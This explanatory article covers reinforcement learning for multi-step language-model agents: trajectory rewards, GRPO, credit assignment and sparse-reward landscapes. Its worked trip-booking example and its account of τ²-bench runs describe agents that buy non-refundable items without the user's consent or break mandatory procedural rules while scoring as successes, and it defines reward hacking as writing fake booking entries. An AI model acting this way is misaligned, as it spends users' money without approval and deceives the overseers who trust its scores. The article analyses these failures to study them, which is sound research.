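# Training language-model agents to complete multi-step plans, and how success scores depart from what users want

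## What does it mean to reward a completed plan rather than a single response?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, draws one, and repeats. A chatbot uses this process to answer a user's message and stops after one reply. An agent uses it for a task that takes several steps. The model writes an instruction to a tool, such as a flight search or a payment service, the tool runs, its output is added to the text, and the model writes the next instruction. An agent may also run code, or write to the user and wait for an answer.

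*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case. A user owes two friends money for a trip to Maui, both have texted the amounts, and the agent has to pay them. It searches the messages for Alice, finds two people with that name, calculates a third of a 330-dollar hotel bill, sends 110 dollars to the right Alice and then looks for Bob. Each action and the observation that follows make up one turn. The full record of the attempt, from the request to the last message, is a trajectory. Tasks in AppWorld, the set of nine simulated consumer apps in which Chen and colleagues trained their agent, can take up to 40 turns. Developers usually set a maximum number of turns, called the interaction budget, after which the attempt ends.

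To make an agent better at such work, developers change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good behaviour and adjusts the parameters until the model assigns those examples a higher probability. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and needs no examples to copy. A grader (a program, another model or a person) gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more probable and low-scoring behaviour less probable. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on what the developer gives the grader to score.

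### One reply, one answer, one trajectory

For chat assistants, the grader scores a single reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model to predict which reply people prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to produce replies that the second model predicts people will prefer. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach from early work on continuing and summarising texts to the standard method for training models that follow instructions.

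For maths and coding questions, the grader doesn't need a model of human preferences. A program can compare the final number with the known answer or run the code against tests. The language model may write thousands of words of reasoning first, but it receives no outside input while it writes. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) therefore treat preference ratings and answer checks as the same formal problem, in which each episode consists of one prompt, one output and one score.

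An agent's task is hard to judge from a single response. The agent's actions change things (money moves, files disappear), it sees only part of the situation at any moment, and the value of an early step may depend on what happens twenty turns later. A rater who saw only the message in which an agent searches for hotels could not tell whether the trip will come in under budget. So the grader scores the whole trajectory. A plan-completion objective rewards an agent for finishing a multi-step task, or the steps of its plan, instead of rating single responses.

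Before language models, as *One Model, All Roles* (2026) recounts, reinforcement learning tasks normally ran over many turns, and often the only score was a win or a loss at the end. Rewarding a completed plan is therefore a return to the field's usual practice, from which single-response training was a departure.

### The objective

The notation here follows Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, with the parameters written in. At turn $t$ of a task $x$,

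$$h_t = (x, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The history $h_t$ holds the task and everything that has happened so far. The letter $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta$, the policy, for the model with those parameters. The model draws its action from the probabilities it assigns given the history, written $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$, where the sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". The environment $P$ (the tools, the websites, the user) then returns the next observation, $o_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t)$. When the attempt ends, the task with all its actions and observations forms the trajectory $\tau$. Training then tries to make the following number as large as possible:

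$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)] = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau).$$

$R(\tau)$ is the reward for the trajectory, $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the current model and its environment produce that trajectory, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, or the average over very many attempts. It is calculated by multiplying the score for each way the attempt could go by its probability, then adding up the results. Graders commonly give 1 for success and 0 for failure, as in *TreeHCA* (2026), and $J$ is then the agent's success rate. An agent that completes three attempts in ten has $J = 0.3$.

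The probability of a trajectory is itself a product over its turns. For a given task and starting observation,

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

Only the first factor contains $\theta$, so training can change how the agent chooses but not whether a hotel sells out. A sold-out hotel can still change the reward from 1 to 0.

The reward also belongs to the trajectory as a whole. An agent that blunders in its third turn, notices in the fifth and repairs the damage by the eighth receives the same 1 as an agent that made no mistake, while nine sensible turns followed by a ruinous tenth receive 0. That is an outcome reward: one score, at the end, for the result. Developers can also give process rewards, which score individual steps along the way. Zhang and colleagues write the objective in a form that covers both,

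$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for the action taken there, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number up to 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ and a reward only at the last step, this is the formula above. With a single step, it is the objective for chat replies.

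### What the grader can look at

Nothing in the mathematics fixes $R$. Developers have filled it in with quite different things:

- **The final state.** In Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer. Afterwards a program compares the shop's or airline's database with the one correct outcome and looks for required facts in the agent's messages. The score is 1 if both match and 0 otherwise.
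- **The share of constraints met.** Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, train agents to plan journeys that must respect a budget, personal preferences and common sense. One of their rewards gives credit for the fraction of checks an itinerary passes. Another pays only for passing them all, so a plan that meets nine constraints in ten earns partial credit under one scheme and nothing under the other. Chen and colleagues use the fraction of unit tests passed.
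- **Milestones.** Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, reward progress through intermediate subgoals, because a lone reward at the end makes it hard to identify the actions that led to success.
- **The plan itself.** Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, have a language model judge whether the agent's tool calls were complete, whatever the final answer. *PEARL* (2026) compares each planned tool with a reference plan, and a plan that stops short forfeits the reward for the missing steps.

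A reward can also combine a check of the completed plan with checks of each turn. *DeepTravel* (2025) gives an itinerary a reward of 1 only if it is feasible and agrees with what the tools returned at every turn.

### A trip under a budget

Suppose a user asks an agent to book flights and three nights in a hotel for at most 900 euros. The agent can search, book and send the user messages. At the end, a program reads the booking records and gives a score of 1 if the bookings exist and the total is within the limit, and 0 otherwise. This test is the success metric. The user also wants the agent to ask before buying anything non-refundable. The program doesn't check this, whether the user wrote it down or thought it too obvious to mention. The user intent is what the user wants from the task, including any limits the user didn't state.

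Three attempts show how the two can part:

| Attempt | What the agent does | Score | Did it respect the user's wish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finds a cheap non-refundable fare, asks, gets a yes, books everything for 870 euros | 1 | Yes |
| B | Books the same fare and hotel at once, for 870 euros | 1 | No |
| C | Asks; the fare rises before the user replies; the trip would now cost 930 euros, so the agent stops and reports back | 0 | Yes |

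Attempts A and B leave identical booking records and earn the same reward. Attempt C earns less than B, though most users would rather have C's agent handling their credit card. Under this metric, asking the user a question never raises the score, but it uses a turn and sometimes loses the reward.

*τ-bench*, a widely used benchmark, has a version of this gap. Its airline rules require the agent to list the details of a booking and get an explicit yes before making it, but the reward depends only on the final database and on whether the agent gave the user the required facts. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a reward of 1 "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for success. They accepted the gap to get a test that is fast and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

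*Willful Disobedience* (2026) re-examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, got perfect scores on τ²-bench, a successor to that benchmark. In 48 of them, the agent had broken at least one procedural rule. These violations did not necessarily wrong customers, since some of the rules are fussy. In 128 of the model's 140 runs, for instance, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the rules forbid and few customers would notice. But breaking an important rule affected the score no more than breaking a fussy one. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a correct end state reached by breaking mandatory constraints a "corrupt success".

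AppWorld's tests cover more of what the user wants than the metric in the trip example, because they also fail an agent that makes changes nobody requested. Still, Chen and colleagues list confirmation steps with the user among the features of everyday life that AppWorld lacks. An agent trained there has no user to consult, so it cannot learn when to ask.

Attempt B's bookings are real and its total is under the limit, so its failure is not reward hacking. In reward hacking, the agent scores well on the success metric in a way that defeats the metric's purpose, for example by writing fake entries into the booking records.

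### Why developers moved to trajectories

Recovering from mistakes matters more in long tasks because there are more chances to make one. If an agent gets each turn right 95% of the time and can't repair a mistake, it completes a 20-turn task only about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). *When to Intervene?* (2026) covers 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Part of the gap is surely because easy tasks are both easier to rescue and easier to finish.

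Flawless demonstrations teach a model little about recovering from mistakes, because they never show what to do after one. A model that has only imitated such demonstrations is in an unfamiliar situation as soon as it makes an error. *Reflective Recovery* (Chen, 2026) describes this problem in reasoning tasks, where models trained only on perfect solutions often struggle to recover from an error, and earlier mistakes mislead them further. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar reason for preferring reinforcement learning for travel planning. It argues that imitation is brittle when conditions differ from the examples, whereas a reward for success directly targets what the developer wants.

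Chen and colleagues started from a model that completed 39.2% of AppWorld's standard test tasks. It completed 6.2% after fine-tuning on demonstrations converted from the benchmark's own solution code, and 71.3% after reinforcement learning. Those particular demonstrations probably account for much of the drop to 6.2%. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts raised the score to 47.9%, or 58.3% when repeated in rounds. Reinforcement learning still beat that by a large margin, 13 points. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in travel planning, where a model with 7 billion parameters succeeded on 19.7% of tasks after training on demonstrations and on 57% to 63% after further reinforcement learning, depending on the reward. Their comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning, because they deliberately kept the demonstration stage small, at 1,198 runs, to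 leave room for exploration afterwards.

Models can still learn from examples how to recover from mistakes. *ReTerm* (2026) took a student model's failed attempts at command-line tasks, had a stronger model continue from the point of failure, and kept about 10,000 of the successful recoveries as training data. But someone has to create such demonstrations deliberately, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning encounters its own mistakes as it trains.

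Developers give similar reasons when describing their own systems. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates graphical interfaces, credits optimisation over whole trajectories with improving error recovery, consistency across apps and task completion. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training on long interactions to improve planning and self-correction. These accounts mostly explain the purpose of the training rather than test its effects under controlled conditions.

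Rewarding completed plans was also cheaper, because a program can often tell whether a task is complete, even when completing it is hard. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) illustrates this with a three-day trip from Hangzhou on which no city, hotel, attraction or restaurant may repeat, and the price of the second night's hotel determines how much the agent may spend on tickets and meals. Finding a plan that meets these constraints means searching an enormous number of combinations, but checking a proposed plan is comparatively simple. The developers generated tasks together with their checking programs, discarded those the model failed in all 100 tries, and kept 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. No person had to demonstrate a solution or rate a reply. Small collections of tasks can also be enough. Chen and colleagues trained their agent on just 24 scenarios.

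Researchers disagree about how far this convenience extends. Li and colleagues, who work on WeChat at Tencent, report that requests with a verifiable answer are scarce in real products and expensive to annotate, so they reward the tool calls instead. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for tool use that combine automatic checks of the database with a judge's assessment of whether the final state satisfies the user's intent. The judge could catch a hotel in the wrong part of town, but if it saw only the final state, it would not distinguish attempt A from attempt B, because the two agents made exactly the same bookings.

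## How does one score at the end train every step?

A trip-booking agent may write several thousand tokens over twenty turns and receive one number for all of them. To learn from that number, the training algorithm needs the gradient of the objective $J(\theta)$, meaning the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average reward fastest. Shen and colleagues derive it from the trajectory probabilities:

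$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum. The environment's terms drop out because training cannot change them, which leaves one term per turn. Each term is the parameter change that would make the agent more likely to repeat action $a_t$ in the same situation. The same $R(\tau)$ multiplies every term, so a score that arrives after turn 20 gives turn 1 the same weight as turn 19.

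With rewards of 1 and 0, this formula strengthens whatever the agent did in its successful attempts and ignores the failures. That works on average but is very noisy, since on an easy task nearly everything the agent does gets strengthened, good or bad. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the agent usually does, and use the difference, called the advantage, in place of the reward. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so subtracting the same baseline for every action leaves the average gradient unchanged.

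Algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimization), long the standard choice for chat assistants, trains a second neural network to predict it. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for maths problems, calculates the baseline from the model's other attempts at the same task, so it needs no second network.

### Multi-turn GRPO

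For an agent, one round of GRPO goes as follows.

1. The agent attempts one task $G$ times from the same starting conditions. The attempts differ because the model draws its tokens at random. Chen and colleagues used six attempts per task, and Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, used eight.
2. The grader gives each trajectory $\tau_i$ a reward $R_i$.
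3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward $\mu$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

4. It attaches $\hat{A}_i$ to every token the agent wrote in trajectory $i$, including its reasoning, its tool calls and its messages to the user. Tool output gets nothing.
5. It adjusts the parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. Then it samples new attempts from the updated model.

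Leaving out the tool output matters because it sits in the same text as the agent's own words. If the algorithm included it, a successful attempt would also train the model to write airline price lists. Including it would also contradict the derivation, as Shen and colleagues point out, because the model didn't choose those tokens.

The full objective, in Shen and colleagues' version with slightly simpler symbols, is

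$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i,t,k}\frac{\min\big(\hat{A}_i\,\rho_{i,t,k},\;\hat{A}_i\,\bar{\rho}_{i,t,k}\big)}{G\,N_i}\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The index $k$ runs over the tokens the agent wrote in turn $t$ of attempt $i$, and $N_i$ is the number of tokens it wrote in the whole attempt. The ratio $\rho_{i,t,k}$ is a token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability when the agent wrote it. The ratio starts at 1 and changes as the algorithm makes several updates from the same batch of attempts. The clipped ratio $\bar{\rho}_{i,t,k}$ is the same ratio limited to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, with any value outside the range replaced by the nearer endpoint.

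Clipping limits how far those updates go. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the agent originally gave the first token of a booking call a probability of 0.30. If the attempt succeeded, the upward push stops once the probability passes 0.36. If it failed, the downward push stops below 0.24. This limit is sensible because a handful of attempts is weak evidence about any one token, but the choice of unit to clip matters a great deal. LOOP, Chen and colleagues' close relative of GRPO, completed 71.3% of tasks on AppWorld's standard test with a separate ratio of new to old probability for each token, 64.1% with one ratio per turn and 53.3% with one ratio for the whole trajectory. With one ratio for the whole trajectory, a shift in a single token's probability can switch off the update for the entire attempt.

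The last term penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from that copy's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty restrains every change, including changes the user would welcome. Developers disagree about whether it is worth including. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents trained with GRPO completed 58.0% of standard tasks with the penalty and 59.0% without it. On a harder set, they completed 39.5% with it and 42.7% without it.

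### Eight attempts at one trip

This example uses the 900-euro trip again, with the same program, which does not account for the user's wish to be asked before any non-refundable purchase. The interaction budget is 20 turns, and the agent makes eight attempts.

| Attempt | What the agent does | Score | Advantage on every token it wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds a refundable fare and books everything for 890 euros | 1 | +1.29 |
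| 2 | Books the wrong dates, notices, cancels for free and rebooks for 880 euros | 1 | +1.29 |
| 3 | Buys a non-refundable fare without asking; total 870 euros | 1 | +1.29 |
| 4 | Finds the same fare, asks the user, keeps checking for a reply and runs out of turns | 0 | −0.77 |
| 5 | Books everything for 940 euros | 0 | −0.77 |
| 6 | Books the flights and forgets the hotel | 0 | −0.77 |
| 7 | Repeats a search with a badly formatted date until the turns run out | 0 | −0.77 |
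| 8 | Reports, wrongly, that no trip under 900 euros exists | 0 | −0.77 |

Three of the eight attempts pass, so the mean score is 0.375. For scores of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. A pass therefore gets $(1 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx +1.29$ and a failure gets $(0 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx -0.77$.

The update makes the purchase in attempt 3 more probable and the question in attempt 4 less probable. It also rewards the wrong-date booking in attempt 2 (+1.29) and penalizes the good flight searches in attempts 5 and 6 (−0.77). These last two errors tend to average out over thousands of groups. Sensible searches appear more often in passes than in failures, and wrong dates more often in failures, so the net change is in the right direction. The push towards buying without asking doesn't average out, because the program never takes a point away for it.

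The algorithm treats asking a question like any other behaviour. If $n$ attempts in a group show some behaviour and a share $p$ of them pass, their advantages add up to $n(p - \mu)/\sigma$. Training therefore discourages asking when the attempts that ask pass less often than the group as a whole. If attempt 1 had also asked and still passed, the advantages of the two attempts that asked would have added up to $1.29 - 0.77 = +0.52$, and the agent would have learned to ask slightly more. But asking takes turns, users are slow or say no, and this score doesn't reward the question itself. Some developers also penalise length. In *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a Minecraft agent with multi-turn GRPO on a pass-or-fail reward minus a small penalty for each token, to favour concise actions. In the trip example,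 such a penalty would discourage questions further.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the group's mean, so the group provides no training signal. This is one reason hard tasks with only one reward, given at the end, are slow to learn.

Dividing by the standard deviation shifts influence towards tasks the agent nearly always fails or nearly always completes. Without the division, the absolute values of the eight advantages in a group with one pass add up to 44% of the total for an evenly split group. With it, they add up to 66%. Chen and colleagues found that the division lowered their agent's score on AppWorld from 71.3% to 61.9%, and they suspect that the agent learns more from tasks it can sometimes solve. Feng and colleagues found that dropping the division helped on some harder tasks and made little difference elsewhere.

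### How much should a long attempt count?

Dividing by $N_i$ gives each attempt the same total weight, however long it is. Many implementations give long attempts more weight than short ones, almost by accident. They split each attempt into one training example per turn to shorten the text the model must process, then average over all the examples, or all the tokens, in the batch.

Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, illustrate the problem with two attempts at one task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. One attempt succeeded in 14 turns and 1,663 tokens, and the other failed after 50 turns and 6,446 tokens. In an average over tokens, the failure gets 79.5% of the weight. If the software also computes the group's mean over turns, it counts the failure 50 times and the success 14 times, so the mean score is 0.22 instead of 0.5.

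The method corrects each distortion separately. The first correction computes the mean and standard deviation over attempts, counting each attempt once. The second averages the training signal within each attempt before averaging across attempts, so each of the $K$ attempts has weight $1/K$.

The trip example can show how the two distortions partly cancel. Suppose the three passes took 10 turns each, the five failures took 20 turns each, and every turn had the same number of tokens. The middle two columns below are calculated from these numbers. The last two show the success rates Zhang and colleagues measured on ALFWorld for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

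| Corrections | Advantage of a pass and of a failure | Total push from passes against failures | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.83 and −0.55 | 1 to 1 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Mean and deviation only | +1.29 and −0.77 | 1 to 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| Weights only | +1.83 and −0.55 | 2 to 1 | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| Both | +1.29 and −0.77 | 1 to 1 | 82.8% | 81.2% |

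Correcting only the mean and deviation leaves the long failures with most of the weight and removes the larger advantages that had offset that weight. The agent learns mostly what not to do, which probably explains the drop to 38.3%. With no corrections, the updates balance overall, but a 20-turn failure counts four times as much as a 5-turn failure, whereas the two count the same when both corrections are applied.

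The gains depend on failures being longer than successes. In ALFWorld they usually are, because a failing agent wanders until it reaches the 50-turn limit. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a described product, successes and failures are closer in length. There the two corrections raised the smaller model's success rate from 65.6% to 70.3% but lowered the larger one's from 64.8% to 57.0%. Each of these results comes from a single training run. In two further runs on ALFWorld, the corrections again helped the larger model, with average success rising from 70.3% to 86.3%.

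Equal weight spreads a long failure's penalty over more tokens, so each token gets a smaller push than a token in a short failure. Zhang and colleagues contrast their method with AsyncWebRL, a 2026 system for web agents that gives longer attempts more weight, so that long failures count heavily and the agent learns to finish efficiently. Attempt 4 is among the longest failures in the group because the agent waited for the user, so AsyncWebRL's weighting would penalise that waiting more heavily.

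### Credit for single turns

These methods still give one advantage to a whole attempt. That crude signal can work well, as Chen and colleagues' results on AppWorld show, but it wastes information. If an agent searches well and then forgets the hotel, it needs many more attempts before the algorithm can separate the effect of the searching from that of the forgetting. Researchers have tried several ways to assign credit more specifically.

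**Separate rewards for separate turns.** The most direct way is to check a turn on its own and apply the result where it belongs. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer trivia questions in two turns, a Wikipedia search and then an answer. The search turn earned 0.2 if the tool call worked and 0.5 if the correct answer appeared in the results. The outcome reward covered the correctness and format of the final answer. The algorithm turns each kind of reward into its own group-relative advantage, $\hat{A}^T$ for the search and $\hat{A}^O$ for the outcome, and assigns

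$$\hat{A}_{\text{search}} = \hat{A}^T + \lambda \hat{A}^O, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{answer}} = \hat{A}^O,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much of the final result the search turn shares. The search gets credit for helping the answer, and the answer gets none for the search.

On questions from the TriviaQA collection, this agent matched the accepted answer exactly 50% of the time. An agent trained on the same rewards added into one number reached 33%, so the 17-point gap comes from where the algorithm applied the rewards. A third agent, trained on the outcome reward alone, scored zero. It also stopped searching and lost most of the required answer format, so its training seems to have collapsed, and its score is a poor measure of outcome rewards in general. Zeng and colleagues tested only two turns, and someone had to write the check for the search. For longer tasks, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning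 with Implicit Step Rewards* lists biased annotation, reward hacking and excessive noise among the ways step-by-step supervision has gone wrong.

**Comparing attempts that reach the same state.** Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, needs no extra checks. It looks through a group of attempts for moments when the environment was in exactly the same state, such as the same page of search results, and compares what the agent did next. Each action gets a return, the discounted sum of the rewards from that turn on:

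$$R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k.$$

The step advantage $A^S$ is an action's return minus the average return of all actions taken from that state, optionally divided by their standard deviation. The final advantage is $A = A^E + \omega A^S$, where $A^E$ is the advantage of the whole attempt, computed as in GRPO. The weight $\omega$ was 1 in the experiments.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with WebShop. In one attempt the agent opens the second item on a results page, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In another it clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a reward of 1 on purchase, the right click has a return of 0.95, the wrong click 0.86 and the next-page click 0. Their average is 0.60, so without the optional division the step advantages are +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. These advantages rank the three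 clicks correctly, which plain GRPO could not do because it gives both clicks in the successful attempt the same credit. The wrong click still has a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO without that division succeeded on 90.2% of ALFWorld tasks, against 77.6% for GRPO, and on 75.2% of WebShop tasks, against 66.1%, averaged over three runs. The extra computation took about half a second of each six-minute training iteration. Zhang and colleagues later found a similar gap on ALFWorld with a smaller model, 88.3% against 74.2%, in one run each. The WebShop gain is less certain, because GRPO's own scores there vary by more than the gain. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO scored 56.8% in Feng and colleagues' set-up and between 47% and 66% in Zhang and colleagues' runs.

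GiGPO depends on states repeating. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states repeated, partly because untrained agents often loop. When no state repeats, $A^S$ is zero and the method becomes ordinary GRPO. *SPADER* (2026) studies agents that use search to answer questions with several correct answers. It argues that search results vary too much for exact matching, and compares attempts at the same step number instead. An agent that books travel would have the same problem, because live airfares keep changing.

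**Dividing the final reward among the steps.** Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, train a small network to estimate how far along a task is. As the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes it, the network gives each intermediate state a progress score $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and a step's credit is the increase it brings:

$$c_t = p_t - p_{t-1}.$$

If the estimate goes from 0.1 to 0.5 when the agent books the flights and to 1 when it books the hotel, those steps get credits of 0.4 and 0.5. The credits along an attempt add up to the total progress, so the method divides the final reward among the steps without increasing it. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5% in success rate over the best earlier method on WebShop, ALFWorld and VirtualHome, another household simulation. *T2SPO* (2026) also estimates progress, but with a ready-made prediction model that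 takes past successful attempts as examples, so it doesn't need to train a separate network. It reports higher success than GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop.

**Predicting the score at every turn.** PPO's second network, the critic, estimates $V(h_t)$, the reward the agent can expect from its current position. An action's credit is the amount by which it changes that expectation:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t).$$

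Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.60 once the agent has found flights and a hotel for 870 euros. Buying at once raises the estimate to 0.85, a credit of +0.25 (with $\gamma = 1$). Asking the user lowers it to 0.45, a credit of −0.15, because agents that stop to ask at this point sometimes run out of turns. PPO usually blends several successive $\delta$ values, and a setting $\lambda$ (unrelated to Zeng and colleagues' $\lambda$) controls the blend. When $\lambda$ is 0, the credit depends on the critic's next estimate, and when it is 1, on the actual outcome. *AttnSR* (2026) describes the calculation for an agent with one final score. The software places the reward on the last token the agent wrote and passes it backwards through the agent's tokens, skipping tool output.

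*ArCHer* (2024), which predates most of this work, trained its critic on whole messages instead of tokens, because a message is the natural unit in a conversation. One model estimated the value of the situation, and another estimated the value of a particular message in it. The agent then learned, token by token, to write messages to which the second model gave high values.

A critic should in principle give the most detailed credit, since it needs neither repeated states nor handwritten checks. In practice it has to be about as large as the agent, which roughly doubles the memory and computation, and Shen and colleagues note that it becomes unstable when rewards are rare or all-or-nothing. Results against GRPO are mixed. On AppWorld, PPO with a critic completed 50.8% of tasks, compared with 58.0% for GRPO, though Chen and colleagues say it needed more tuning. In Feng and colleagues' tests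 on ALFWorld, PPO scored well below GRPO with the smaller model (54.4% against 72.8%) and slightly above it with the larger one (80.4% against 77.6%).

### Finer credit for a faulty score

GiGPO, SPA-RL and PPO all start from the grader's score and assign credit for it to individual turns. If the score doesn't reflect what the user wanted, these methods still identify more precisely which turns earned it.

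In attempts 3 and 4 of the trip, both agents reached the same page with the same cheap, non-refundable fare. One bought it and passed, and the other asked and failed. Plain GRPO gives the purchase +1.29 and the question −0.77, a gap of 2.07, but it gives every other action in each attempt the same value, so the choice between buying and asking doesn't stand out. GiGPO would group the two steps because they share a page, and compare the actions directly. If no other attempt reached that page and $\gamma$ is 1, the step advantages after dividing by the standard deviation are +1 and −1. Adding these to the GRPO values gives the purchase +2.29 and the question −1.77, a gap of 4.07 at the turn where the agent chose between asking and buying. The agent would learn to buy without asking from fewer attempts than under plain GRPO. PPO's critic would have much the same effect, because it learns to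 predict the program's score and has no information about the user's annoyance.

Separate rewards for separate turns differ in that they let the developer add new information. A check that the agent got the user's approval before any non-refundable purchase would penalize the purchase in attempt 3. The booking records alone could never justify that penalty. The improvement would come from the new check, though, and somebody would have to know that the user cared about refunds to write it.

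## How does rewarding completion change the reward landscape?

The reward landscape is a terrain in which each point is a policy and its height is that policy's expected reward, $J(\theta)$. Training moves the model uphill in small steps, estimating the slope from a few attempts at a time. If the agent starts on flat ground and finds no slope, training can't guide it toward a peak, however high the peak is.

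When single replies are rated, a slightly clearer reply tends to get a slightly better rating, so there is usually a small improvement for training to reward. With a pass-or-fail score for a whole plan, most small improvements don't change the reward. Careful and careless passes also earn the same reward, and the extra turns give the agent more chances to find a way to pass that the developer never intended.

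### Level ground far from success

Suppose a plan has $n$ steps, the agent gets each one right independently with probability $p$, and it can't repair mistakes. Then $J = p^n$.

| Chance of getting a step right | 20-step plan completed | 50-step plan completed | All eight attempts at the 50-step plan fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.001% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 12% | 0.5% | 96% |
| 95% | 36% | 7.7% | 53% |
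| 99% | 82% | 61% | under 0.1% |

The reward landscape is nearly flat where the agent is weak and steep where it is already good. Raising $p$ from 95% to 96% increases success on the 50-step plan from 7.7% to 13.0%. Raising it from 80% to 81% increases success from about one attempt in 70,000 to one in 38,000, an improvement too small to detect in any training run.

Training can miss a slope in the reward landscape even when one exists. At a success rate of 7.7%, all eight attempts in a group fail about 53% of the time, leaving the agent nothing to learn from that group. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, a developer would need about 25 groups, or 200 attempts of up to 50 turns each, to get one group with both a success and a failure.

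Real agents repair mistakes, so their success falls more slowly with length than this calculation suggests. But real tasks vary in difficulty, which increases the share of groups in which every attempt fails. If half the tasks are impossible for the agent and it completes 15.4% of attempts at the rest, its average is still 7.7%, but 63% of its groups fail entirely instead of 53%.

Shen and colleagues describe a loop they call the "sparse-reward closure". Rewards that arrive rarely, and only at the end, leave whole groups of attempts with identical scores. The update then carries no information, so the agent keeps producing poor attempts and rewards stay rare. They say rewards become even sparser as the loop continues, but the loop alone can't explain this. A group with identical scores has no advantages and leaves the parameters unchanged, so the agent would stop improving but wouldn't get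 worse without some other source of drift.

Choosing easier tasks helps less with agents than with maths questions. A developer can measure how hard a maths question is and drop it if it is too hard. Shen and colleagues point out that an agent task's difficulty depends on which tools the agent decides to call, so the set of useful tasks shifts as the agent changes. They describe two methods that partly address the problem. WebRL, for web agents, keeps generating new tasks to suit the agent's current ability. ARPO, for agents that operate graphical interfaces, stores successful attempts and, when every attempt in a group fails, replaces one of them with a stored success. Because it needs a success to store, ARPO trains only on tasks that a baseline agent has solved at least once.

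NGRPO, a method for single-turn reasoning, instead includes an imaginary perfect attempt when averaging the group's rewards. The real failures then fall below the average and get a negative advantage. This makes the agent less likely to repeat them but doesn't indicate what it should do differently.

### Every pass has the same height

In the trip example, a 620-euro trip and an 899-euro trip both score 1. An attempt that also cancels the user's existing hotel reservation scores 1 too, unless the program checks for that. All passing attempts get the same score, regardless of their cost, their side effects, or whether the user consented.

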